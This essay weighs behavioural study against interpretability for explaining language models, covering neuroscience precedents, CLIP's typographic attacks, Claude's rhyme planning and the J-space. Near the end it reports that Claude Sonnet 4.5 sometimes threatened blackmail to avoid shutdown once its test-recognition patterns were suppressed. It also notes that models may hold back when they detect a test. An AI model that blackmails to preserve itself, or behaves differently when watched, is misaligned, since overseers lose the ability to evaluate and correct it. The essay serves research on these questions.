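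The third example comes from weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they generate. If two fish discharge at the same frequency, they interfere with each other, so each shifts its frequency, which is called the jamming avoidance response. In 1963 Watanabe and Takeda put a fish in a small tank, picked up its field and played it back at a slightly different frequency, which reliably triggered the response. Because researchers could now produce and measure the behaviour at will, Walter Heiligenberg could later trace its circuit from the senses to the motor output. Krakauer and colleagues call this perhaps the most complete account of such a circuit in any vertebrate.

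Researchers kept applying electrical signals across the whole fish. Later, they tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated the signals that reached their brains. This showed that prey distort the electric field only in a small area, while the fish treat signals across the whole body as communication. The researchers then tried small, local distortions and found a filtering system in the hindbrain that earlier experiments had missed.

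The fish provide the best evidence of the three examples, because a particular discovery about the brain depended on a better description of behaviour. They also show that the description does not have to cover everything the animal does. Heiligenberg needed an account of the behaviour he was explaining, but he traced the jamming circuit before anyone had properly described how the fish hunt.

Krakauer and colleagues hedge their conclusion, saying that neural study is best done after behavioural work "in most cases" and that behavioural research comes first "for the most part". The rule applies only when the aim is to explain a behaviour, so someone studying the chemistry of a receptor can ignore it. They also expect findings about neurons to help, in turn, to correct the account of the procedure. They are stricter in their closing sentence, where they make independent, detailed study of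 the behaviour a condition of properly describing its neural basis. The evidence from the fish supports the hedged version better than the strict one.

### The microprocessor study

Krakauer and colleagues cite a study of a computer chip as an empirical demonstration. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers completely understand this chip, which reads, decodes and carries out one instruction after another, so the researchers could check whether their methods led to the right answer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect, which let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record the activity of every transistor and wire.

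They used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as behaviours. Nobody played them, because the simulation was too slow and lacked the hardware for a player's input. Each "behaviour" was ten seconds of a game starting up.

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of forcing the transistor on | Number of transistors |
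|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the argument. A neuroscientist who saw similar results in a brain might conclude that the 186 transistors in the second row specialise in one game, and start looking for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors help carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. If only one of the three games needs an operation while starting up, the transistors behind that operation will look specific to that game, even though a fourth game might need them too.

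Other methods also produced results that were easy to misread. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions of the chip found some real connections but missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those matches were correct but did not show how the chip processes information. The researchers had complete data, but their methods could not get from the activity of transistors to the larger units, such as registers and adders, that engineers use to explain the chip.

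Krakauer and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the study treated behaviour. They say it examined only a fragment, ten seconds of start-up, and tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. In their view, an engineer should first study the objects on the screen, the scoring and the response to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip makes the game possible.

Jonas and Kording did not try that approach, nor did they compare researchers who studied the games first with researchers who did not. Their experiment shows that certain methods failed on certain data, but not that describing behaviour would have led to success. There is reason to doubt that it would have, because the chip is a general-purpose processor and what appears on the screen depends largely on the game's program. A perfect description of Donkey Kong might reveal a lot about that program but very little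 about how the chip adds.

Jonas and Kording suggest three things that would have helped. One is control over the code, so that the chip could repeat a single operation while they damaged its parts. Another is better theory, which would have let them know to look for adders. They also want better data analysis, including methods that look for hierarchical structure. Only the first involves behaviour, and it calls for an artificial task rather than closer study of a natural one. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on the study, suggests that researchers might recover the chip's organisation from the inside by describing one module at a time and combining the results with the wiring diagram. It notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are.

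The suggestion to control the code is useful for language models. A researcher who ablated attention heads one by one and recorded which benchmark scores fell could easily label one a "history head" even if it did nothing specific to history. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk in their GPT-2 study by comparing prompts that differed in whether a name was repeated.

### Replies from neuroscientists

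According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, the message of *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* probably seemed obvious to most psychologists, but neuroscientists began debating it at once. In *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Psychology Need?*, Parada and Rossi (2018) largely agree with the message and add that psychology needs a model that takes account of the neurobiological mechanisms underlying behaviour. They say psychology has a long history of describing and changing behaviour but lacks such a model.

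David Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, later defended the behavioural side in a reply to György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who wants to start from the brain and let psychological concepts emerge from what researchers find there. The reply, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020), compares two ways of studying how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A researcher can start with this ability and look for its mechanism, or start with certain neurons in the owl's brain, notice that signals reach them through fibres of systematically different lengths, and ask what the arrangement is for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured those fibres so carefully without a candidate function in mind.

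The history of the owl research supports them. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that a brain could locate a sound by delaying the signals from the two ears by different amounts and detecting which delayed signals coincide. Later experiments largely confirmed this in barn owls. But Jeffress's proposal was a theory of how to solve a problem, and few behaviours have a theory as precise. Poeppel and Adolfi themselves ask that behavioural and neurobiological evidence count equally, and accept that starting from the brain can be fruitful.

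In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) accepts that the examples in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* are success stories, but he credits their success to computational theories and says that most behaviours have no such theory to guide research. He thinks that building one may first require testing animals under highly artificial conditions. In one of his examples, four people spent six weeks wearing moulds that changed the shape of their outer ears. At first they could hardly tell how high up a sound was coming from, but they recovered over several weeks. When they took the moulds out, they could locate sounds normally straight away, so their brains had kept the old mapping between sounds and locations alongside the new one. The artificial manipulation revealed an ability that nothing in ordinary adult life requires.

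Froemke also describes an intervention that exposed the limits of a behavioural test. Many studies had linked the hormone oxytocin to pair bonding in prairie voles. In 2023 Berendzen and colleagues reported that voles without the oxytocin receptor still preferred their partners on the standard test. A follow-up by the same group found a clear deficit when the animals had lived together for six hours instead of five days. About half the pups of mothers without the receptor died, whereas nearly all the pups of ordinary mothers survived. A description of partner preference based only on the five-day test would have missed the deficit at six hours, which the researchers noticed because they had altered the mechanism.

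### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) apply the neuroscience argument to language models. They criticise research that looks inside a model for beliefs, desires and intentions. Researchers typically select an internal representation, list the features that a belief (for example) should have, and check whether the representation has them. In the list Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024, beliefs must be generally true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide what the system does. Researchers usually look for such representations with probes, and still disagree about whether probes have found a general "truth direction" in models.

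Friedman and Duede argue that these tests cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An engineer might design a bridge on the assumption that every lorry will be overloaded without believing that this will happen. Such an assumption can meet many of the criteria for belief, because it guides action, can apply across subjects and has to fit with the engineer's other assumptions. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the practical stakes separately and see which one has an effect. A probe that has learned only to sort true sentences from false ones cannot show whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it.

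The example shows that the usual probing experiments vary too little, but not that measuring outputs is necessary. A researcher could raise the stakes in a prompt, keep the evidence the same, and use a probe to see whether the model's internal activity changes. Friedman and Duede come close to granting this when they say that designing a suitable dataset for a probe would be a research task in itself.

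Friedman and Duede give a similar example about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may have settled on "hat" as the last word while "cat" still influences how it writes the line. The philosopher Williams takes this as evidence that Claude lacks the kind of commitment that intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well also keep a Plan B. The internal finding fits both readings, and they think choosing between them may require a wider view of how the model behaves.

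To study a model's desires, they suggest giving it choices, including some that affect its own "survival", and watching what it does. They do not reject internal methods, but expect them to provide less than half of the explanation.

To vary a model's situation, researchers need some idea of what its environment is. Friedman and Duede treat language models as conversational agents, whose environment is the conversation, and identify four dimensions that researchers can change:

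- the model's weights and standing instructions, for example through fine-tuning;
- the prompt, including its purpose, its wording and the order of its parts;
- the tools available, such as a search engine, a coding environment or email;
- the context window, meaning the earlier conversation that the model can still use.

Fine-tuning is an odd thing to count as part of the environment, because changing the weights is more like altering the animal than moving it to a new habitat. Emergent misalignment shows how far-reaching the effects can be. A behaviour that changes after fine-tuning may have been stable in the original model.

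Friedman and Duede illustrate their approach with an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025). The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then took part in debates, faced attempts at persuasion or read about the subject. When the researchers repeated the questions, both the stated views and the choices had shifted. This finding is useful to anyone deploying a model for long conversations, whether or not the model believes anything. But it leaves the original question open, because the shift could come from a belief responding to new arguments or from an acceptance responding to a new situation.

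### Severe tests

Friedman and Duede want behavioural research to use severe tests, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. A truth probe is not a severe test of whether a model has beliefs, since it could also succeed on a model that merely accepts claims. Raising the stakes is a more severe test if doing so would very probably change what a model merely accepts.

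Friedman and Duede also apply the idea to claims that a model lacks an ability. To test such a claim, researchers need situations in which a model with the ability would almost certainly show it. For example, if a model fails at long division when it has to answer in a single word, that is weak evidence that it cannot do long division. The evidence is much stronger if it still fails with clear instructions, several wordings of the problem and plenty of room to write out the steps. A model that recognises a test and holds back could still defeat the method, and Friedman and Duede say that researchers will have to allow for such strategic behaviour.

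Even a severe test supports a conclusion only about the contexts it covers. Friedman and Duede admit that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as responsible caution. But they set out to help people decide when to trust and deploy models, which mostly means predicting behaviour in untested situations. Extending a result to those situations requires some reason to think they resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. More behavioural tests can provide that reason, and in some cases so can knowledge of the mechanism.

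### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Researchers can record an open language model completely and rerun it exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede quote, say that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" (large language models), while the behavioural evidence is more limited than it is for humans. They see this access as an advantage for researchers looking for mental states inside models.

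Jonas and Kording also had perfect access to a microprocessor that behaved identically every time, and their study shows the limits of that advantage.

However, access makes experiments easier. Jonas and Kording note that neuroscientists cannot make a brain run simple custom code to separate one kind of computation from another. Researchers studying a language model can get closer to this by writing thousands of prompts that differ in one respect. Behavioural work can supply good hypotheses about both brains and networks, but researchers can test a rough hypothesis on a network straight away.

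Animals and language models also differ in how researchers can choose which behaviours to explain. Krakauer and colleagues count a response as a behaviour, rather than just a reaction to a stimulus, only if it matters to the animal's life in its native habitat. Rodents, for example, run from a hawk diving at them but ignore birds of a similar size flying straight over, so a researcher knows that this distinction is worth explaining. A language model has no native habitat. Developers train it first to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer, and users may use it for anything from poetry to software. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-2's completion of a sentence about Mary and John counts as a behaviour by this standard. Friedman and Duede offer conversation as a substitute for the habitat, but conversation covers so much that it gives little help in choosing.

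Froemke doubts that the standard works for many animals either. Humans and mice are generalists that adapt to very different surroundings, and he suggests that the native habitat of common laboratory mice is now the animal facility. He would choose behaviours by their effect on an objective outcome, such as whether offspring survive. For a language model, people would have to choose the outcome, such as whether its code runs or whether its medical advice harms anyone. That would give researchers a reason to study some behaviours before others, but a software company and a health regulator could reasonably prioritise quite different behaviours.

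## The case for looking inside without waiting

A researcher who cannot decide which behaviour to explain could start with the parts of the network instead, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Zoom In*. They ask what researchers would find if they treated single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study and spent thousands of hours tracing how the neurons connect.

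Olah and colleagues compare looking inside neural networks to looking through a microscope. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, from the 1660s, contained the first picture of a cell. Hooke could draw cells without a theory of what they do. The biology that eventually followed was not just "more careful zoology", because it studied objects that nobody had known about. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some people find research like theirs too qualitative to be scientific, and reply that the discovery of cells was qualitative too.

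The same history suggests that such work can take a long time to explain anything. Theodor Schwann set out an early version of cell theory in 1839, more than 170 years after Hooke's drawings. One of his three claims, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

### Features and circuits for their own sake

Olah and colleagues make three claims, which they call speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are *features*, most of which respond to something a person can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A feature may be one neuron or a combination of several. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

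Their main evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Some of its early neurons seem to detect curves, each at a particular angle. When the team generated images to excite these neurons, the images contained curves. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves and rotated photographs. As a picture turned, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They found in the weights that each neuron receives positive connections from simpler curve detectors at points along the curve, and negative ones from detectors for the opposite angle. Finally, they set a group of weights by hand according to this account, and the resulting neurons responded much like the originals.

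The team gathered much of this evidence by varying the input and observing when a neuron responded and when it stopped. This is close to behavioural characterisation, except that it describes a neuron rather than the network's output.

InceptionV1 also contains neurons that nobody had predicted. They respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch of the image and smooth texture on the other. These neurons confused the team at first, but they seem to help the network find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. The team learned something about the inside of the network from this discovery, but nothing new about how it labels photographs.

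Olah and colleagues start with small circuits because they think a whole network is so complicated that it is very difficult to make reliable statements about its behaviour. Anyone who claims to understand a small circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. Statements about circuits cover much less than statements about whole networks, but Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a network's behaviour down into statements about its circuits.

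"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" admits one serious obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

The claim that features recur is relevant to the Newformer, a model with an unfamiliar design that Holtzman and colleagues imagine. If the same features form in very different networks, findings about them could outlast any one design, as descriptions of outputs are supposed to. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in four image classifiers but call their evidence anecdotal. If the claim is mostly false, they say, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

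### CLIP and the written word

Advocates of this natural history argue that it is useful even to people who care mainly about a model's outputs, because looking inside can uncover behaviours that nobody had thought to test. One of the best-known examples comes from CLIP, an image-recognition system that OpenAI announced in January 2021.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Training teaches the two networks to match each image in a batch with its caption. To classify a new image, a user writes captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a plane", and CLIP picks the one that matches best.

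Tests of CLIP's outputs had shown that it could recognise sketches, cartoons and statues of objects before anyone published a study of its neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues then looked for neurons that might explain this ability. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". The team also checked 50 neurons sampled from one late layer and judged that 76% had a clear meaning.

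Because such neurons react strongly to writing, Goh and colleagues wondered whether a handwritten label could make the model misclassify an object. They stuck wrong labels on everyday objects, which often changed the classification. To measure the effect, they pasted a word in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often the model's first choice became the target category. When a photograph of a chihuahua had the word "pizza" on it, the model classified it as a pizza with a probability of 83.7%.

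The team found the words for these attacks both by looking through the neurons for any that seemed sensitive to particular text and by running an automatic search through the names of the categories.

| Category the attack aims for | Text on the photograph | Where the text came from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Search of category names | 62.2% |
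| Siamese cat | meow | Neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Neurons | 36.4% |

Searching category names requires no access to neurons, and it was enough to show that the weakness exists. Studying the neurons revealed attacks that such a search would miss, because "meow" and three dollar signs are not category names. According to OpenAI, a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs, which let the team get a dog classified as a piggy bank.

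It is less clear that the idea for the attacks came entirely from looking inside the model. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read and later proposed the attacks. The credits do not record whether he noticed the reading in CLIP's outputs or in its neurons.

Tests of outputs have since confirmed the effect. In *Pixels still beat text*, a researcher pasted handwritten labels on small photographs from ten categories. CLIP classified 87.37% of the photographs correctly without labels and all of them when the label was right. *SCAM* (2025), a dataset from Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, pairs real photographs containing misleading text with copies that have the text removed. The text significantly shifted the predictions of newer models, including models that answer questions about pictures. Digitally added text shifted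 predictions as much as real text did, which supports Goh and colleagues' method of measuring the effect.

Behavioural work is still needed to identify what kind of mistake this is. A classifier that must choose one category for an apple with "iPod" written on it cannot name both, so its choice of "iPod" does not show that it failed to detect the apple.

The neurons also suggested biases that nobody had confirmed in outputs. One neuron links immigration with Latin America, and another links terrorism with the Middle East. Goh and colleagues treat these as warnings rather than proof of prejudice, since a neuron for hateful content could help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that rebuts it. They add that CLIP might have biases few people would think to look for, such as treating parents differently when a child's drawing is in the background. Checking for such a bias would require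 testing CLIP's outputs.

Other discoveries started with a model's behaviour. OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP their own photographs and noticed that it could often identify pictures taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one, so a catalogue of neurons would have missed this ability.

### Strings that models could not repeat

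Anomalous tokens are a cleaner example of how studying a model's internals can reveal unexpected behaviour. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were examining the embeddings, or lists of numbers, that represent tokens in GPT-J, an open language model. They found odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" close to the centre of the set. When they asked OpenAI's models to repeat these strings, the models often evaded the request, insulted the user or gave an unrelated word, such as "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp".

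Some of the strings were Reddit usernames. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the strings had been common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the models, so the models would have had almost no chance to learn what to do with them.

A simple output test, asking the model to repeat a token, confirmed that something was wrong. Anyone could have found the same behaviour by running the test on each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, but there was little reason to try until the embeddings looked strange. Looking inside helped Rumbelow and Watkins decide what to ask. It did not give them a mechanism, because the position of an embedding does not explain how the network gets from "SolidGoldMagikarp" to "distribute".

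### Rhymes and sums

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its examples is a rhyming couplet. People knew from the outputs that the model could rhyme, but not whether it chose the rhyme in advance or wrote most of the line and then looked for a word that fitted. The team expected the latter, but they found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

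Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found similar planning with a different technique. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude normally continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" was already present in Claude's internal activity at the start of that second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme affects a word that comes before it.

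This would be hard to establish from outputs alone. A researcher could collect thousands of couplets and show that "morning" usually comes before "light", but that would also happen if the model chose "morning" first and then found a rhyme to follow it. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by directly changing the model's plan.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model adds. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

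The sum is right, and the explanation describes a correct way to get it. The mismatch appears only when someone compares the explanation with the computation. Errors on harder sums might have hinted at an unusual method, for example if the last digit were right more often than the rest, but a researcher would still have needed internal evidence to confirm it.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues were looking for something more general than a plan for one poem. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it mentions them. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer of the network affects what the model will say, now or later:

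J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the network's activity at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts to capture a general tendency rather than the use of a concept in one sentence. They then apply the network's usual step for turning its last layer into token scores, which gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce.

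Only a few of these words are strongly active at once. The *J-space* consists of the activity patterns that a small number of them, typically up to 25, can combine to form. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

For example, Claude can complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-space, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". They tried such replacements on 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, and 70% produced the expected new answer in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than replacing the answer, which suggests that the two are separate steps and that the "spider" pattern was not simply carrying the answer "8".

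People already knew from outputs that models could answer such questions. *J-Space* (2026), a partly sceptical article on the website Hugging Face, points out that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had also traced hidden multi-step reasoning. The newer finding is that some tasks depend on the J-space and others do not, even when they use the same information. Given a passage in Spanish, Claude can continue it, name its language or name a famous author who wrote in that language. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

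Line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, and it can also say how many characters a line contains. Changing the number in the J-space changed Claude's stated count from 46 to 65 but did not move the line break. The original outputs gave no sign that the two tasks use the count differently.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers suppressed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse than a much smaller model at summaries and rhyming poems.

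Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic" and many of the others "flexible", but they concede that they can't always predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic processing in language models could be defined as processing that doesn't need it. If researchers adopt that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space becomes true by definition. To test the claim, they need a separate way to tell the two kinds of task apart, such as how often a task occurs in training text or how well the model handles an unfamiliar version of it. Krakauer and colleagues made a related complaint about mirror neurons.

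The J-space also led to a prediction. If a model reasons with the same representations it would use to talk about its reasoning, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does without the interruption. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to stop and reflect. They report that it then behaved better in the original situations without the interruption, although they had not trained it on good behaviour. Suppressing the implanted concepts undid most of the improvement.

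This may be the best evidence in the J-space work that studying a model's internals can lead to new behavioural findings, because a theory about those internals suggested a training method and the outputs changed as predicted. However, research on emergent misalignment had already shown, from outputs alone, that the effects of training on one narrow thing can spread to others. Improvement after ethical training is therefore not surprising in itself. The main support for the theory is that the improvement depended on the implanted concepts.

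### Has interpretability only confirmed what people suspected?

Holtzman and Tan object that interpretability has mostly confirmed hypotheses that researchers already held. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, they also reply to Olah and colleagues' picture of neural networks as organisms. They say that nothing in this picture is specific to mechanistic interpretability, since experiments with prompts can just as easily produce claims that can turn out to be false. They add that if people met an intelligent alien species, playing simple card games with the aliens would teach them many things that dissection would be unlikely to reveal.

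Their charge fits the J-space work better than the other cases. Gurnee and colleagues took their list of properties from global workspace theory, an account of how some information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning. They then tested whether a model had something with those properties. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space report was still changing while they commented on it, partly in response to their questions. But Gurnee and colleagues selected the representations for only one of the properties, availability for speech, and say they were surprised to find the others.

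The charge does not apply to the rhymes or the anomalous tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise and found that it planned. Rumbelow and Watkins had no hypothesis about strings that models cannot repeat. The charge is perhaps half right for CLIP. Someone on the team already knew that the model could read, but the neurons showed which words would mislead it.

Several of these findings concern how a model does something people already knew it could do. Holtzman and Tan could fairly say that prompting has revealed more new abilities, and these cases don't contradict that. The cases are also successes that researchers chose to publish. They show that an unguided search can work, but nobody has counted the hours researchers spent looking at neurons without finding anything.

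Holtzman and Tan claim that one advantage of studying language models is that, unlike people, they "do not suffer from observer effects". The J-space work gives a reason to doubt this. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

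Switching off those patterns may have changed more than the model's recognition of the test, and the altered model is not the one people use. A more convincing scenario, which the unaltered model did not recognise as a test, would be better evidence of how it behaves. Looking inside the model gave researchers a reason to write one. Someone who read only the outputs would have recorded that Sonnet 4.5 does not blackmail people in this situation, and might not have investigated further.

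## The cases for starting from the training task and for revising both together

Researchers can catalogue a network's neurons or its outputs for years without explaining the network. Psychologists have argued about this problem since 1973, when Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. Commenting on the papers from a symposium, he admired the experiments but doubted that they were adding up to a theory. He listed nearly sixty established phenomena, such as people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. He also listed about two dozen either/or questions that psychologists hoped to settle with such phenomena, such as whether the mind handles items one at a time or all at once. He feared that thirty more years of this work would produce another hundred or so phenomena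 and dozens more questions, but no mature science.

Newell wanted researchers to build complete models, such as a single program that performs many tasks, because one set of assumptions would then have to fit many results. He also told experimenters to find out which method a person was using, and never to average results across methods. Likewise, if a language model has memorised the answers to some questions and works out the rest, its average score describes neither process.

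### Effects and capacities

Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"*, explains why a list of effects is not a theory. When people hear a recording of "ba" while watching a face say "ga", many of them hear "da". Psychologists call this the McGurk effect, but the name only describes a regularity that still needs explaining. Cummins thinks psychologists should mainly explain capacities, such as the ability to understand speech, and that effects are often by-products of how a system exercises a capacity.

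His example is two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in schools, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. Both have the same capacity, but the second takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the first takes about the same time for both. The delay is an effect, and good evidence of which procedure a machine uses. But someone who had only a table of delays might never realise that the machines were multiplying.

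Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, turn this into advice about the order of work. A researcher should start with a capacity, state precisely which output it produces for each input, and check whether any realistic system could do the computation in a reasonable time. Some theories fail before anyone has run an experiment. Researchers can then use experimental effects to choose between the remaining theories.

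Holtzman and colleagues prefer a few short rules that predict a lot, so Newell's objection applies less to their programme than to a catalogue that only gets longer. But Cummins's objection still applies, because a short rule that predicts when a model will get stuck in a loop does not explain why it gets stuck.

### Deriving predictions from next-word prediction

Engineers wrote down the objective they use to train a language model, whereas psychologists have to guess which problems shaped human memory or vision. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from that training objective. "Autoregression" here means predicting the next word from the words before it. They compare their approach to explaining an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors faced. Clark's nutcrackers, for instance, live on thousands of seeds that they bury each year, and do better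 on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food.

This is the study of ciphers that Holtzman and Tan cite as a success for prompting. It later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). The experiments consist entirely of prompts, but the hypotheses came from an analysis of training.

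One prediction is that models will do better at tasks that are common in internet text than at equally simple tasks that are rare, because they have seen more examples of the common ones. Another is that they will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and probability should be irrelevant. To derive the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect looking for the output that maximises

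P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the input fits a candidate answer, and the second is how common that answer is in text. If a model had mastered a cipher, the first factor would be zero for every answer except the right one, and the second would make no difference. In a neural network, the first factor is rarely exactly zero for any answer, so common sentences have an advantage.

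Some invented numbers show how large this advantage can be. One of the study's coded test sentences is "Well, if they don't code, so be it." Suppose a model gives this sentence a fit of 0.9 and the version with "come" instead of "code" a fit of 0.05. If the "come" version is 100 times more common, the model rates it more than five times as likely as the right answer. If the message had said "come", the same factors would have made the right answer 1,800 times as likely as the wrong one.

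The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | Common task or probable answer | Rare task or improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 1, or a shift of 2 | 82% | 2% |
| Decode a shift of 13 into an ordinary sentence, or into scrambled words | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words to give an ordinary sentence, or scrambled words | 97% | 53% |
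| Join the first letters of some words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order, or descending | 82% | 80% |

The last two rows provide a useful check. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order was mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4's accuracy on the two differed a lot. Mentions of ascending and descending order differed by a factor of only about 1.5, and its accuracy hardly differed. The cipher results are also hard to explain by difficulty, since a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, which GPT-4 decoded 76% of the time.

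McCoy and colleagues could also predict some of the mistakes. They took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely one, and found that both models tended to put the likely word back. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about collaborating with "otters" as one about "others". GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, such as the opening of Hamlet's best-known speech. This fits the argument from Bayes' rule, because a model that learns little from the input has to rely more on which sentences are common.

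The theory does not explain all the results. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mixture of documents. GPT-4 also decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as a sentence about a "decryption" and a "programming language", even though those words are less common than the correct ones. They probably came from the instructions, which mentioned a cipher. The researchers reached this explanation by reading the mistakes.

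The theory also does not describe a mechanism. McCoy and colleagues expect a model's behaviour to resemble that of a system that calculates the two factors and multiplies them, but they say explicitly that they do not claim the model does this. Simple prompts were enough for their purposes because they claim only that some versions of the tasks are harder than others, not that models are incapable of them.

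### Tests on reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that it had trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. The preview did much better than earlier models, but the probability of the answer still affected its performance. Its accuracy at decoding a cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

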